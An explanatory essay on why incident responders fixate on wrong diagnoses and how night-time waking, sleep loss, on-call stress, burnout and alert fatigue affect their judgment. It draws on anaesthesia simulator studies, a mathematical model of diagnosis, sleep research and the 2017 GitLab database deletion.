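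Responders may also fail to think of a better explanation. Woods and colleagues call knowledge inert if people have it but do not recall it when they need it. An engineer might explain certificate expiry well in an interview but not think of it when payments stop. Responders must also decide how strongly to prefer a single cause over a combination. If an outage has two causes, fixing one may bring no visible improvement, and the team may wrongly conclude that it was not a cause.

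Experience seems to help on balance. In *How residents think and make medical decisions*, surgical and emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) worked through simulated critical care cases. The more experienced ones made fewer reasoning errors, including fewer cases of anchoring (staying too close to a first impression). But Ortega and Nasrullah, citing *No simple fix for fixation errors* (Fioratou, Flin and Glavin, 2010), warn that past cases can also bias people towards a familiar conclusion. Both could be true, since an experienced doctor knows more possible causes but also recognises a familiar pattern sooner and with more confidence.

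### Thirty-nine residents and a blocked breathing tube

The most informative experiment on fixation comes from anaesthesia. *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) studied 39 advanced anaesthesia residents from several teaching hospitals during required training in a simulated operating room, which was fully equipped and staffed and had a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

Each resident had to take over the anaesthetic for a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon the monitor showed her blood oxygen falling, and it became difficult to push air into her lungs. Several diagnoses were plausible, such as an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but some of the available evidence contradicted each one. The true cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Too little air got through to keep her alive, and treating the other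 conditions gave no lasting improvement.

Rudolph recorded what the residents said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and later reviewed the video with them. From their words and actions, she identified four patterns. *Stalled* residents could hardly form a diagnosis and did very little. *Fixated* residents soon settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it. *Vagabonding* residents jumped between diagnoses without testing any thoroughly. Rudolph took the term from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who had seen similar behaviour in public officials working on policy problems. *Adaptive* residents formed one or more diagnoses and worked through the standard steps for treating and testing them, which let them rule some out.

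Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give these figures:

| Pattern | Residents | Cleared the tube | Diagnoses considered (mean) | Times they considered their favourite (mean) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
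| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Of the residents, 28 percent showed fixation and 44 percent showed vagabonding. The vagabonding residents considered more alternatives than anyone else, which earlier researchers had generally recommended as a way to avoid fixation, but none of them cleared the tube. The standard procedures for the most popular diagnoses had about four steps, and these residents typically took only one or two before moving on to another diagnosis.

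A vagabonding resident may well think of the correct diagnosis and then drop it before testing it properly. This distinguishes vagabonding from "everything but this", which can look similar to an observer because people jump from one diagnosis to another in both.

The fixated residents considered almost four diagnoses each, but they explored the alternatives only briefly and went back to their favourite ten times on average. Many also repeated the same treatment instead of moving on to the next step. Rudolph concluded that the residents failed because they had trouble reflecting on their own view of the situation, communicating, and noticing their mistakes as they made them, not because their technical knowledge was weak.

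The four groups may be less distinct than the table makes them look. Rudolph derived the patterns from the same 39 performances that the table describes, and used the number of diagnoses and treatment steps to help define them, so the groups would be expected to differ on those measures. Only adaptive residents cleared the tube, which is stronger evidence of a difference, but the adaptive pattern could be a result of finding the right diagnosis as well as a cause. A resident who reaches the right diagnosis gets encouraging results and has good reason to continue through the steps, which makes the performance look more systematic.

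The study also used a single scenario with a deceptive fault, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often anaesthetists fixate at work, let alone how often software engineers do. People with similar training failed in opposite ways when they faced the same fault, and this finding generalizes better.

### How belief can shut out evidence

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll then built a mathematical model to explain how one mechanism could produce both kinds of failure. The 2008 paper lists the model's equations, and *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) explains the reasoning behind them at greater length. A version appeared in the *Academy of Management Review* as *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009).

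The model follows an imaginary doctor for 25 minutes. The doctor has a leading diagnosis, and P is how plausible it seems to her, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). P starts at 0.5.

The doctor works through the treatments and tests for the diagnosis, and these produce evidence. C is the evidence so far, on the same scale from 0 to 1. It starts at the diagnosis's initial plausibility, because nothing has yet confirmed or refuted it. As she works, C moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. The time constant is eight minutes, so C covers about 63 percent of the distance to 1 or 0 in the first eight minutes.

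She does not take the evidence at face value. The more plausible her diagnosis seems, the less weight she gives to what she sees. With w for that weight:

w = (1 − P)^k

The exponent k sets how strongly confidence reduces her openness. If k is 0, she always gives the evidence full weight. If k is 1, her openness falls by as much as her confidence rises, so at P = 0.8 she gives the evidence a weight of only 0.2.

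She then combines the evidence with the assumption that she is right, which counts as a value of 1:

New assessment = wC + (1 − w)

P moves towards this new assessment with a time constant of two minutes, because people take a while to absorb information and change their minds:

Change in P per minute = (wC + (1 − w) − P) / 2

When P is at its starting value of 0.5 and k is 1, the weight on the evidence is 0.5. If the evidence is neutral (C = 0.5), the new assessment is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. That is 0.25 above P, so P rises by 0.125 a minute and the doctor grows more confident even though the evidence is neutral.

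With k = 0.15, the weight is 0.5^0.15, or about 0.90. The same neutral evidence gives a new assessment of about 0.55, and P rises by only about 0.025 a minute.

The difference is larger when the evidence completely contradicts the diagnosis (C = 0). With k = 1, the new assessment is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals P, so the doctor's confidence does not change. With k = 0.15, the new assessment is about 0.10 and P falls by about 0.20 a minute.

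The authors matched three values of k to the patterns in the simulator. They used 1 for fixated doctors, 0.15 for vagabonding ones and 0.5 for adaptive ones. At P = 0.5 the equations give:

| k | Weight on evidence | Change in P per minute, neutral evidence (C = 0.5) | Change in P per minute, complete disconfirmation (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixated) | 0.50 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 (adaptive) | 0.71 | +0.073 | −0.104 |
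| 0.15 (vagabonding) | 0.90 | +0.025 | −0.201 |

When k is 1, the equation for the change in P, the doctor's confidence in her diagnosis, simplifies to C(1 − P)/2. This can never be negative, so contrary evidence can slow the growth of her confidence but can't reverse it. Her confidence also starts to grow at once, while contrary evidence takes many minutes to build up. In the solution for a wrong first diagnosis, the evidence for that diagnosis has fallen to 0.18 after eight minutes, but P has risen to 0.86.

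Morrison and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling interpretation loop. A rise in P lowers the weight on the evidence, which makes the next assessment more favourable and raises P again. The doctor keeps running tests and seeing the results, including contrary ones, but gives them less and less weight.

In the model, the doctor can also change her mind. While she works on the leading diagnosis, the plausibility of an alternative rises from 0, with a time constant of four minutes. It rises more slowly when P is above 0.5, because a confident doctor spends less effort on other ideas. As soon as the alternative seems more plausible than the leading diagnosis, she switches to it. She then has to start the tests for it from the beginning, and another alternative begins to form.

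In the main simulations, the doctor's fourth diagnosis is correct. With k = 1, she stays with her first diagnosis throughout, so she never reaches the fourth. With k = 0.5, her confidence in the first diagnosis rises to about 0.58, then falls, and she switches after about four minutes. She rejects the second and third in the same way, and stays with the fourth as the evidence begins to confirm it. With k = 0.15, she drops the first diagnosis after only about 2.6 minutes. She also reaches the fourth, but confirming evidence builds up too slowly to keep her from moving to a fifth, and she keeps switching after that.

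### Why some stubbornness and faster tests help

The model suggests that people need some self-confirmation, though researchers usually treat it as a fault. With every diagnosis, there is a time when the doctor has begun testing but doesn't have the results yet. If nothing supports her belief during that time, an untested alternative can easily look better, since there is no evidence against it either. Some bias towards her own idea keeps her working on it until the results arrive. In the simulations, a moderate bias led her to reject three wrong diagnoses and keep the right one, while a weaker bias led her to reject all four.

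In an outage, this would apply to an engineer who suspects a memory leak and needs ten minutes of measurements to confirm it. While she measures, colleagues may suggest three other causes in the chat channel. If she drops the measurements to pursue each suggestion, she will end up with several half-tested ideas. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation may increase vagabonding. They expect the risk to be greatest when the problem is urgent and unfamiliar, information arrives slowly and there are many plausible causes, as is the case in many outages.

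Faster action can also prevent failure. The model of the vagabonding doctor was run with k still at 0.15 and time constants for acting that ranged from 1 to 16 minutes. She kept the correct diagnosis when the time constant was shorter than about seven minutes and rejected it when the time constant was longer. Her reasoning was the same in every run, but in the faster ones the confirming evidence arrived before an alternative could overtake the diagnosis. Doctors who generated new ideas more quickly also had to act more quickly to keep the correct diagnosis.

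The case for slowing down under pressure depends partly on whether evidence arrives during the pause. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence keeps arriving while a person waits, but in the model of Morrison and colleagues, it arrives only when the doctor acts. A pause to think then gives alternative diagnoses time to develop but brings no new evidence. Responders get some evidence passively, from monitoring, but many of their questions need a test. An engineer who can switch off a suspect feature in one minute will learn more from testing the idea than a colleague who needs a 20-minute deployment to do it, and is less likely to abandon the idea too soon.

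Speed helps less when self-confirmation is strong. The 2007 paper concludes that if belief affects interpretation strongly enough, neither acting quickly nor having alternatives readily available will make a difference. The equations place that point roughly between k = 1 and k = 2. With k = 1, the doctor stays fixated for the full 25 minutes at the normal pace, but if the time constant for acting drops from eight minutes to one, an alternative overtakes her wrong diagnosis within five minutes. With k = 2, faster tests would not correct her diagnosis, because her confidence would rise by 0.125 a minute from P = 0.5 even if the evidence completely contradicted it.

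The kind of action also matters. The fixated residents were busy, but many repeated a treatment that had already failed. In the model, acting means moving through different steps that each reveal something new, so a third restart of the same server would hardly count. Speed is also a poor goal when an action could do lasting damage. The model doesn't account for this risk because it doesn't represent the patient's condition.

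These results offer a possible explanation for the residents' behaviour but do not establish it. The authors chose k and the time constants partly to reproduce Rudolph's four patterns, so the match between model and data is weak evidence that the mechanism is real. They acknowledge that the model would also produce fixation if new hypotheses came too slowly, without any stronger bias. They write that they had "fundamentally too little data and too many ways to model problem solving".

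Wrong diagnoses are also easier to detect in the model than in many outages, because in the main simulations the evidence against them always grows as the doctor works. (The paper reports that its main results hold when wrong diagnoses are partly correct.) Bluesky's network traces, by contrast, pointed to the wrong cause. When tests support the wrong diagnosis, acting faster only produces misleading evidence sooner.

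### Is fixation just a label applied with hindsight?

Some safety researchers doubt that "fixation" explains anything. Sidney Dekker makes the best-known case for this view in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, a handbook for accident investigators. His argument rests on hindsight bias, in which knowing how events turned out distorts our judgment of the people involved. An investigator who knows the cause can see at once which cues mattered, but the people in the incident saw those cues among many others and didn't know which would matter.

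Dekker compares an unfolding accident to a winding tunnel. The investigator stands outside and sees the whole route, including every turn that would have avoided the disaster, while the people inside see only what is around them. They would have acted differently if they had known where they were heading, so the investigator has to work out why their actions made sense to them at the time.

Psychological labels can make it harder to explain why responders kept a wrong diagnosis. Dekker mainly criticises "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness", which mostly restate that people failed to notice something the investigator now knows was important. Such labels are judgments presented as explanations, and they are hard to prove wrong because nobody has tied them to specific behaviour. The same objection applies to "fixation" if the only evidence for it is that people kept a wrong diagnosis.

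Dekker argues that the "opportunities to revise" in Woods and colleagues' definition of fixation stand out as events only in hindsight. To the people involved, nothing happened at the time that called for a decision, so they carried on with what they were doing.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 shows how hard this question can be to answer. The ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board and an autopilot that relied on a satellite receiver for the ship's position. Soon after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver began estimating the position without correcting for wind and current. The only signs were a few short beeps and a small code on a tiny display, several metres from where the crew normally worked. The navigator kept plotting the ship's position every hour from the faulty data. About 34 hours after leaving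 port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

Dekker argues that, from inside the situation, the crew had no compelling reason to suspect anything. The autopilot had been reliable, and when they checked the satellite position against a separate radio system early in the voyage, the two agreed to within about a mile. But the radio system was still available as a backup, and another comparison could have revealed the error. Woods and colleagues count cues that were only "potentially available", so the case may meet their definition of fixation, as an example of "everything is okay". Whether it should count depends on how much checking we can reasonably expect when everything seems normal.

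The same criticism applies to an example in Ortega and Nasrullah's article. An eight-year-old boy died of cardiac arrest after staff gave him an intravenous feed with ten times the prescribed potassium. Ortega and Nasrullah classify this as "everything but this", because the team did not consider excess potassium as the cause. That may have been a serious error, but their brief account mentions no sign during the resuscitation that pointed to potassium, so it does not show that the team held on to a belief against the evidence.

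Woods and colleagues, who defend the concept of fixation, themselves warn of a "great danger" of hindsight bias in deciding whether a cue should have alerted someone, and hindsight is one of the main subjects of their book. Dekker accepts that some people become locked into one interpretation while others change theirs too often, and he discusses both as patterns of failure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to use the term "fixation", which may be useful for describing behaviour over time but doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

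Researchers can test the description in simulators. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) studied how 30 anaesthetists handled emergencies on a computer simulator, partly because looking back at real incidents has shortcomings and serious incidents are too rare to observe as they happen. In a simulation, researchers choose the cause in advance and record which cues appear and when. Everyone faces the same problem, so researchers can compare people who failed with people who succeeded.

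In Rudolph's study, that comparison answers much of the objection. Seven residents cleared the tube, so at least some people with similar training could use the evidence under the same pressure. The fixated residents also differed from the others in ways an observer could count without knowing what was wrong with the patient, such as returning to a favourite diagnosis ten times. Fioratou and colleagues describe laboratory work in which psychologists use puzzles to induce fixation and then study how people escape from it. This would be impossible if fixation existed only in the minds of investigators.

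But a simulation doesn't remove hindsight entirely, because the researchers still know the answer when they classify behaviour and decide which cues should have changed someone's mind. In a stricter test, observers would rate the recordings without knowing the cause, using criteria fixed beforehand. Researchers could also ask responders every few minutes how confident they were in their diagnosis. If confidence kept rising while contrary readings appeared on their screens, that would be direct evidence of the loop that Morrison and colleagues propose and would give an estimate of k for each person.

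Dekker's criticism works better against the popular explanation that people fixate because of "confirmation bias", meaning that they look only for evidence that supports what they already believe. Dekker finds little evidence that people in changing situations do this, and notes that they almost always have alternatives in mind. Rudolph's figures support this, since the fixated residents considered nearly four diagnoses each. Like Dekker's account, the model of Morrison and colleagues doesn't need selective search. Both attribute the problem to how people interpret new evidence in the light of their existing beliefs.

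The evidence from simulators justifies treating fixation as a real pattern of behaviour, but it does not show that a particular team fixated during a real outage. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know what was on the responders' screens, when it appeared and what they said about it. Software teams are unusually well placed to find out, because chat transcripts and records of which dashboards people opened often survive, as they did at Etsy. "Fixation" is a fair description if those records show engineers reading a measurement that contradicted their diagnosis, explaining it away and repeating the same repair. If the measurement was on a dashboard that nobody had reason to open, it is more useful to ask why the monitoring did not alert them to it.

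## How does being woken at night affect a responder's judgment?

The residents in Rudolph's simulator were awake and at work when their patient's oxygen began to fall, but an on-call engineer may have to form a diagnosis two minutes after waking. What people usually call fatigue in her case covers at least four conditions. Sleep inertia is the temporary impairment of alertness and thinking just after waking. The need for sleep grows with every hour a person stays awake, and sleep debt builds up over several short nights. The body clock, an internal rhythm of about 24 hours, makes people least alert in the early morning. Some of these conditions wear off while she works on the outage, and others get worse.

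### How long each kind of tiredness lasts

Sleep inertia usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to wear off, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, though some studies have found effects lasting up to two hours. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* explains that it tends to be worse when people wake from deep sleep, wake at the low point of the body clock or are already short of sleep. All three can easily apply to a responder paged at night.

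In a 2006 study, Adam Wertz, Kenneth Wright and colleagues measured sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, in nine healthy volunteers (University of Colorado Boulder, *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation*). The volunteers slept eight hours a night in a laboratory for six nights and practised a test of adding two-digit numbers hundreds of times. They did worst in the first three minutes after waking, when they scored lower than they did after more than 24 hours without sleep. The most severe effects were generally gone within ten minutes.

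An engineer woken after four hours' sleep by an unfamiliar fault may do worse than these volunteers, who had slept well and knew the task thoroughly. But we can't estimate from nine people doing sums how badly a newly woken engineer will read a dashboard.

Researchers often compare the effect of long hours awake with that of alcohol. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, concluded that moderate fatigue impairs performance more than the legally prohibited level of alcohol does. Maruff, Falleti and colleagues (2005), in *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance*, reviewed three studies of this kind. They thought it sound to express fatigue as an equivalent amount of alcohol, but found statistical flaws in all three studies. The equivalence also applies only to the tests used, which mostly measured simple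 skills such as reacting quickly, so it does not show that a tired engineer diagnoses faults like a drunk one.

Sleep debt builds up more slowly. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) cites an experiment in which people spent only four or six hours in bed each night for 14 days. Their attention and speed of thinking kept getting worse. An engineer whose sleep is cut short every night of a two-week rotation could therefore be in a poor state by the end, even if no single night was very bad.

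The body clock reaches its low point between about 3 and 5 a.m. in people who normally sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. This may affect the quality of the code they write. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that the number of bugs in code changes varies with the hour at which developers submit them. That variation could also reflect who works at night and on what, so it is weak evidence about the body clock.

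| Condition | When it is worst | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep inertia | The first few minutes after waking | Time, usually 15 to 30 minutes |
| Hours awake | Late in a long day, or in a response that runs through the night | Sleep |
| Sleep debt | After a run of short nights | Longer sleep over several nights |
| Body-clock low | About 3 to 5 a.m. | Morning |

### A page at 3 a.m.

Suppose an engineer falls asleep at 11 p.m. and her phone wakes her at 3 a.m. with an alert about failing payments. At 3:03 her sleep inertia is still at its worst. The most severe effects have probably passed by 3:10 and most of the rest by 3:30, though some may last until 5. Her body clock is also at its low point from 3 to 5. If she restores the service at 5, can't get back to sleep and works until 6 p.m., she will have been awake for 15 hours after only four hours of sleep.

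Now suppose a colleague was still up at 3 a.m. finishing a migration. He also got up at 7 a.m., so he has been awake for 20 hours. He has no sleep inertia, but he will probably get worse as the night goes on, while she improves over her first half hour awake. If a risky decision can wait ten minutes, waiting is likely to help her but won't help him.

The first minutes after waking matter because responders read the alert and form their first explanation then. If a responder blames the wrong component at 3:03, she may still be defending that idea at 3:40, when her head is clear. A quick rollback is still fairly safe in those first minutes, but it isn't safe to delete data, or to approve an AI agent's proposed repair if she can't yet follow its reasoning. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* cites aviation incidents and accidents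 in which pilots made poor decisions after waking from planned naps during a flight.

### Feedback blunting

Sleep-deprived people also have trouble changing a choice that has stopped working, which is more relevant to diagnosis than slow arithmetic is. Paul Whitney, John Hinson and their colleagues at Washington State University found this in research that Ferguson describes for the university in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. They wanted to explain why sleep loss seemed to have little effect on decision making in laboratory tests, even though investigators had partly blamed it for several disasters, including the Chernobyl meltdown. They suspected that the usual tests were too static, because people in real emergencies must keep adapting to the results of what they do.

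In the *Feedback Blunting* (2015) experiment, 26 adults spent six days and nights in a laboratory, and 13 of them, chosen at random, went without sleep for 62 hours. Participants then saw numbers on a screen and had less than a second to respond to each one or hold back. They earned pretend money for responding to a "go" number and lost it for mistakes. They had to learn which numbers were which from their gains and losses. Later, the researchers swapped the "go" and "no-go" numbers without warning.

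The rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleep-deprived ones had almost no success even after 40.

When sleep-deprived participants learned the result of a choice, their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, rose less than usual. The researchers called this feedback blunting. A sleep-deprived person may notice an error, but the error has less influence on what she does next. The group also had lapses of attention, but these could not account for the failure to adapt, and a test of working memory, which holds information for immediate use, showed no significant decline.

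Few engineers stay awake for 62 hours, but Lim and colleagues report that Honn and colleagues found a similar effect after 30.5 hours, using a version of the task that put less strain on memory. Being awake that long is like getting up at 7 a.m. and working through the night until 1:30 the next afternoon. The replication compared only 11 sleep-deprived people with 8 rested ones, and Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, rated its quality as low.

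A larger experiment shows what remains difficult even when people know that the situation has changed. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, tested 49 adults, 34 of whom had been awake for 31.5 hours. Participants saw pairs of letters and clicked the left mouse button when X followed A, and the right button for every other pair. After 160 pairs, the researchers told them that the rule had changed and that they should now click left only when Y followed B. These are the results under the new rule:

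| Pair | Correct button | Left clicks, sleep-deprived | Left clicks, rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| B then Y (new target) | Left | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| A then X (old target) | Right | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| A then Y | Right | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| B then X | Right | 23.1% | 19.7% |

The sleep-deprived group clicked left for the old target about eight times as often as the rested group. To measure how well people told the new target from the old one, the researchers used an index called d′:

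d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If people clicked left equally often for both pairs, d′ would be 0. The average rates in the table give a d′ of about 3.9 for the rested group and 2.3 for the sleep-deprived group. Tired people still followed the new rule most of the time, but they kept slipping back to the old one. An engineer in this state might accept that the database is healthy and still find herself back on its dashboard.

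This difficulty seems to be separate from lapses of attention. Participants with one version of a gene for a dopamine receptor remained flexible without sleep, but their attention suffered like everyone else's. The gene groups were small, with only 34 people in total.

Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson (2023), in *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, suggest that the underlying problem is memory, because sleep loss makes it harder to link pieces of information to one another and to their context. In one experiment they describe, sleep-deprived people who correctly recognised a word were worse at recalling whether a man or a woman had spoken it. By the same reasoning, a tired responder might remember that the team restarted a server, switched off a feature and saw errors fall, but forget which step came before the fall. That would make it harder to learn from the repair, even if she could see every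 result on her screen.

### Less extreme sleep loss

The participants in these experiments missed at least a whole night's sleep. An engineer woken by a page might lose only an hour or two, and the evidence on partial sleep loss is less consistent.

Lim and colleagues had 36 adults spend five hours a night in bed for one week and nine hours a night for another, with recovery time in between. At the end of each week, participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between two islands. One island gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, with a 10 percent chance on every turn that these rates would swap. Participants felt much sleepier after the short nights, but they chose the better island just as often.

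The researchers did find a difference in how people were choosing. In their model, a player keeps an estimate Q of how good an island is, and updates it after each visit:

New Q = Q + η(R − Q)

R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Well-rested players had a learning rate of 0.86 for rewards, so one reward would move an estimate from 0.5 to 0.93. After a week of short nights, their learning rate for rewards was higher still and their choices were more random. Their learning rate when no reward came did not clearly change.

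Reacting too strongly to good news is a different problem from ignoring feedback. Many outages include brief recoveries that don't show the fault is fixed, such as the stable period after one of the restarts in the first STELLA case. An engineer who overreacts to such a recovery may decide that a restart has worked and go back to bed before the fault returns.

Other studies disagree about how sleep loss affects people's response to negative feedback. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 people after two nights with four hours in bed. Lim and colleagues note that short sleep made people in that study less sensitive to negative feedback but did not change their response to rewards. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* also reports that people used negative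 feedback less, and suggests that reduced attention may partly explain this, which conflicts with the view of Whitney's group.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt when rules or circumstances change. Eight found that sleep loss reduced it, six found no significant effect and two found a temporary improvement. The remaining study found greater harm in overweight participants. The reviewers conclude that a night without any sleep consistently reduces flexibility, while the effect of partial sleep loss is unclear. But their table includes one study in which 24 hours awake made no significant difference, and another in which scores improved. None of the studies had more than 66 participants.

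Two French studies that Sun and colleagues include are especially relevant because they tested working doctors. In total, 91 doctors took a card-sorting test after either a night at home or a night shift. The test requires people to work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes, so feedback blunting should lower their scores. Neither study found a significant change, although the doctors' working memory and speed of thinking did get worse. The test may be too easy to show the effect, or doctors who work nights may get some sleep during a shift or have learned to cope. Whatever the reason, it would be wrong to assume that every engineer who is up at night has lost the ability to change her mind.

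### Could tiredness cause fixation?

Feedback blunting seems likely to cause fixation. In Morrison and colleagues' model, an adaptive doctor who is 50 percent confident gives the evidence a weight of 0.71. Suppose sleep loss reduced that weight by 30 percent, to about 0.5. Like the fixated doctor, she would then stay just as confident even if the evidence completely contradicted her diagnosis. The 30 percent is invented, because nobody has measured this weight in tired responders, but the example shows that a moderate loss of sensitivity to evidence could be enough to cause fixation.

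Lim and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that support this idea. Participants had to combine the starting odds of an event with new evidence about it. When they were short of sleep, they relied more on the starting odds and less on the evidence. A responder who did this would stay close to her first impression.

Sleep loss might equally have the opposite effect. If it makes choices more random, as Lim and colleagues found, a tired engineer could drop a correct diagnosis before she has finished testing it. She would then resemble Rudolph's vagabonding residents more than the fixated ones. The effect could depend on how much sleep she has lost and how strong the early evidence for one explanation is.

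Nobody appears to have directly tested how being woken at night affects a responder's judgment. *The impact of sleep on resident clinical reasoning*, by Capaldi, Aidara and colleagues, reviewed 31 studies of medical residents and found that, overall, too little sleep harmed their reasoning, particularly among the less experienced. The studies measured outcomes such as diagnostic accuracy, medical errors and speed, but the review's summary includes nothing on whether residents revised a wrong diagnosis. Most studies relied on residents' own reports of how much they had slept.

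Simulated emergencies come closest to what an on-call engineer faces, but the results conflict. *Simulation study of rested versus sleep-deprived anesthesiologists* (Howard, Gaba and Smith, 2003) found that lack of sleep worsened the mood and reactions of 12 anaesthesia residents but not their clinical performance. *Effect of sleep deprivation after a night shift duty* (Arzalier-Daret, Buléon and Bocca, 2018) tested anaesthesia trainees in simulated crises, both rested and after a night shift. Observers who did not know whether the trainees were rested gave them lower scores after the night shift. In a trial that Respiratory Therapy (2026) describes, residents who had nap breaks during 24-hour shifts scored 11 percent higher on skills such as leadership in a simulated cardiac arrest.

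In *Exploring sleep duration and clinical reasoning process in resident physicians*, Collen, Durning and colleagues (2024) studied the reasoning of seventeen residents, who watched short videos of patients and thought aloud about the diagnosis, once after a month of hospital duty and once after a month in outpatient clinics. Their reasoning showed more problems, such as disorganised knowledge, when they had slept less and the video contained distractions. But they slept only about 25 minutes less per night during the hospital month, and the two kinds of work differ in many other ways, so sleep may not be the reason.

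Rudolph's scenario of the blocked breathing tube would make a good test. Researchers could put residents through it after a normal night or a night awake, randomizing either the order of the conditions or who is assigned to each. They could then count how often residents in each condition returned to a favourite diagnosis and how many steps they took to test it. A similar experiment with engineers and a deliberately misleading fault would be even safer, because it could use a copy of the system.

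### On-call nights without a call

Engineers may sleep badly on call even if nobody pages them. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep* attributes this to uncertainty about whether a call will come, worry about missing it and thoughts about what it might require. *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* mentions similar apprehension among firefighters and rail workers.

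It is harder to show how much sleep people lose on nights without calls. The usual source for the claim that they lose sleep is a 2017 review of eight studies of people on call at home. The review found that being on call seemed to shorten sleep and usually made it worse, but Soon's *Does Being On Call Cost You Sleep Even When Nobody Calls?* (2026) points out that the eight studies did not separate nights with calls from nights without them. Soon cites a more direct comparison that used recordings of brain activity, but it involved only five ships' engineers.

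Larger studies have the same limitation. *On-call work and health* describes a study in which 198 train engineers kept activity logs for 14 days and had more trouble falling asleep and staying asleep when they were on call. In *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia*, 80 percent of 211 workers said they usually slept less than seven hours when on call. But 66 percent said the same of ordinary workdays, so most were short of sleep even when they weren't on call.

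Some evidence suggests that waiting for a call is stressful in itself. IT World Canada's *Tech doesn't sleep, so when do on-call developers?* describes a University of Hamburg study of 132 employees in 13 organisations, some of them in IT. Their morning levels of cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, were higher during on-call periods. The British Psychological Society, describing what appears to be the same research, adds that the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of interruptions the day before.

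Research on technology workers is sparse. *Effects of On-Call Work on Well-Being* (Bamberg, Dettmers and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 31 employees of an IT service company four times during a week on call and four times during a week off call. When on call, they were more irritable, in a worse mood, and spent less time on social activities and housework. *Need for Sleep* (2018) reports an experiment on novice developers who had missed a night's sleep. The researchers left to later studies which mistakes tired developers make and how sleep loss affects software maintenance, which is closer to outage work than writing new code is.

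### Burnout and alert desensitisation

Burnout can make a responder slow or careless at night, and one good night's sleep would not fix it. It is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work that develops over months of stress. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites a survey of 50 security practitioners in which 44 percent reported severe work-related stress and burnout. It also cites research on security incident responders in which burnout was linked to poor sleep and the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress.

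Burnout and poor sleep occur together so often that it is difficult to tell which of them causes errors. *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors* examined both in a survey of 7,538 doctors. Doctors with very severe sleep-related problems had 2.94 times the odds of reporting a serious medical error compared with those who had few. Adjusting for burnout reduced the figure to 1.97. Poor sleep therefore seems to matter apart from burnout, although making a serious error may also cause a doctor to sleep badly.

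Alert desensitisation is the habit of paying less attention to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. It can affect an engineer who is well rested and likes her job. Suppose an alert fires 40 times a year, and the database is really failing only two of those times. Each alert has a 5 percent chance of being real, so she has some reason to glance at her phone and go back to sleep. But if she does this for all 40, she will miss both failures.

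The company would have to make the alert more accurate or stop sending it at night, because more sleep would not change those odds. The 38 false alerts also interrupt her sleep, so they can leave her more tired and less inclined to get up for a real failure. An observer can't tell from an ignored page whether the engineer was groggy, was burnt out or had learned that the alert was usually wrong. A manager who blames tiredness may give her a day off and leave the faulty alert in place.

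### The GitLab deletion of 31 January 2017

The best-known outage associated with a tired engineer happened at GitLab, which hosts software projects. GitLab kept its main database on one machine, the primary, and a continually updated copy on another, the secondary. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) begins in the late afternoon, when an engineer took a snapshot of the database for testing. From about 19:00 UTC, the database came under heavy load, which the company blamed partly on spam, and engineers spent several hours getting the load under control.

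At around 23:00, the secondary fell so far behind that it stopped copying. To restart the copying, an engineer emptied the secondary's data folder and ran a program that copies everything from the primary. The program hung with no explanation. The team changed a setting, found that the database would not restart, changed another setting and tried again, but the program still hung. At about 23:30, an engineer thought that files from an earlier attempt might be in the way and deleted the folder again, but this time he was connected to the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained.

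His diagnosis was also wrong. A colleague who had not been around that evening later explained that the program normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. GitLab had not included this in its own instructions.

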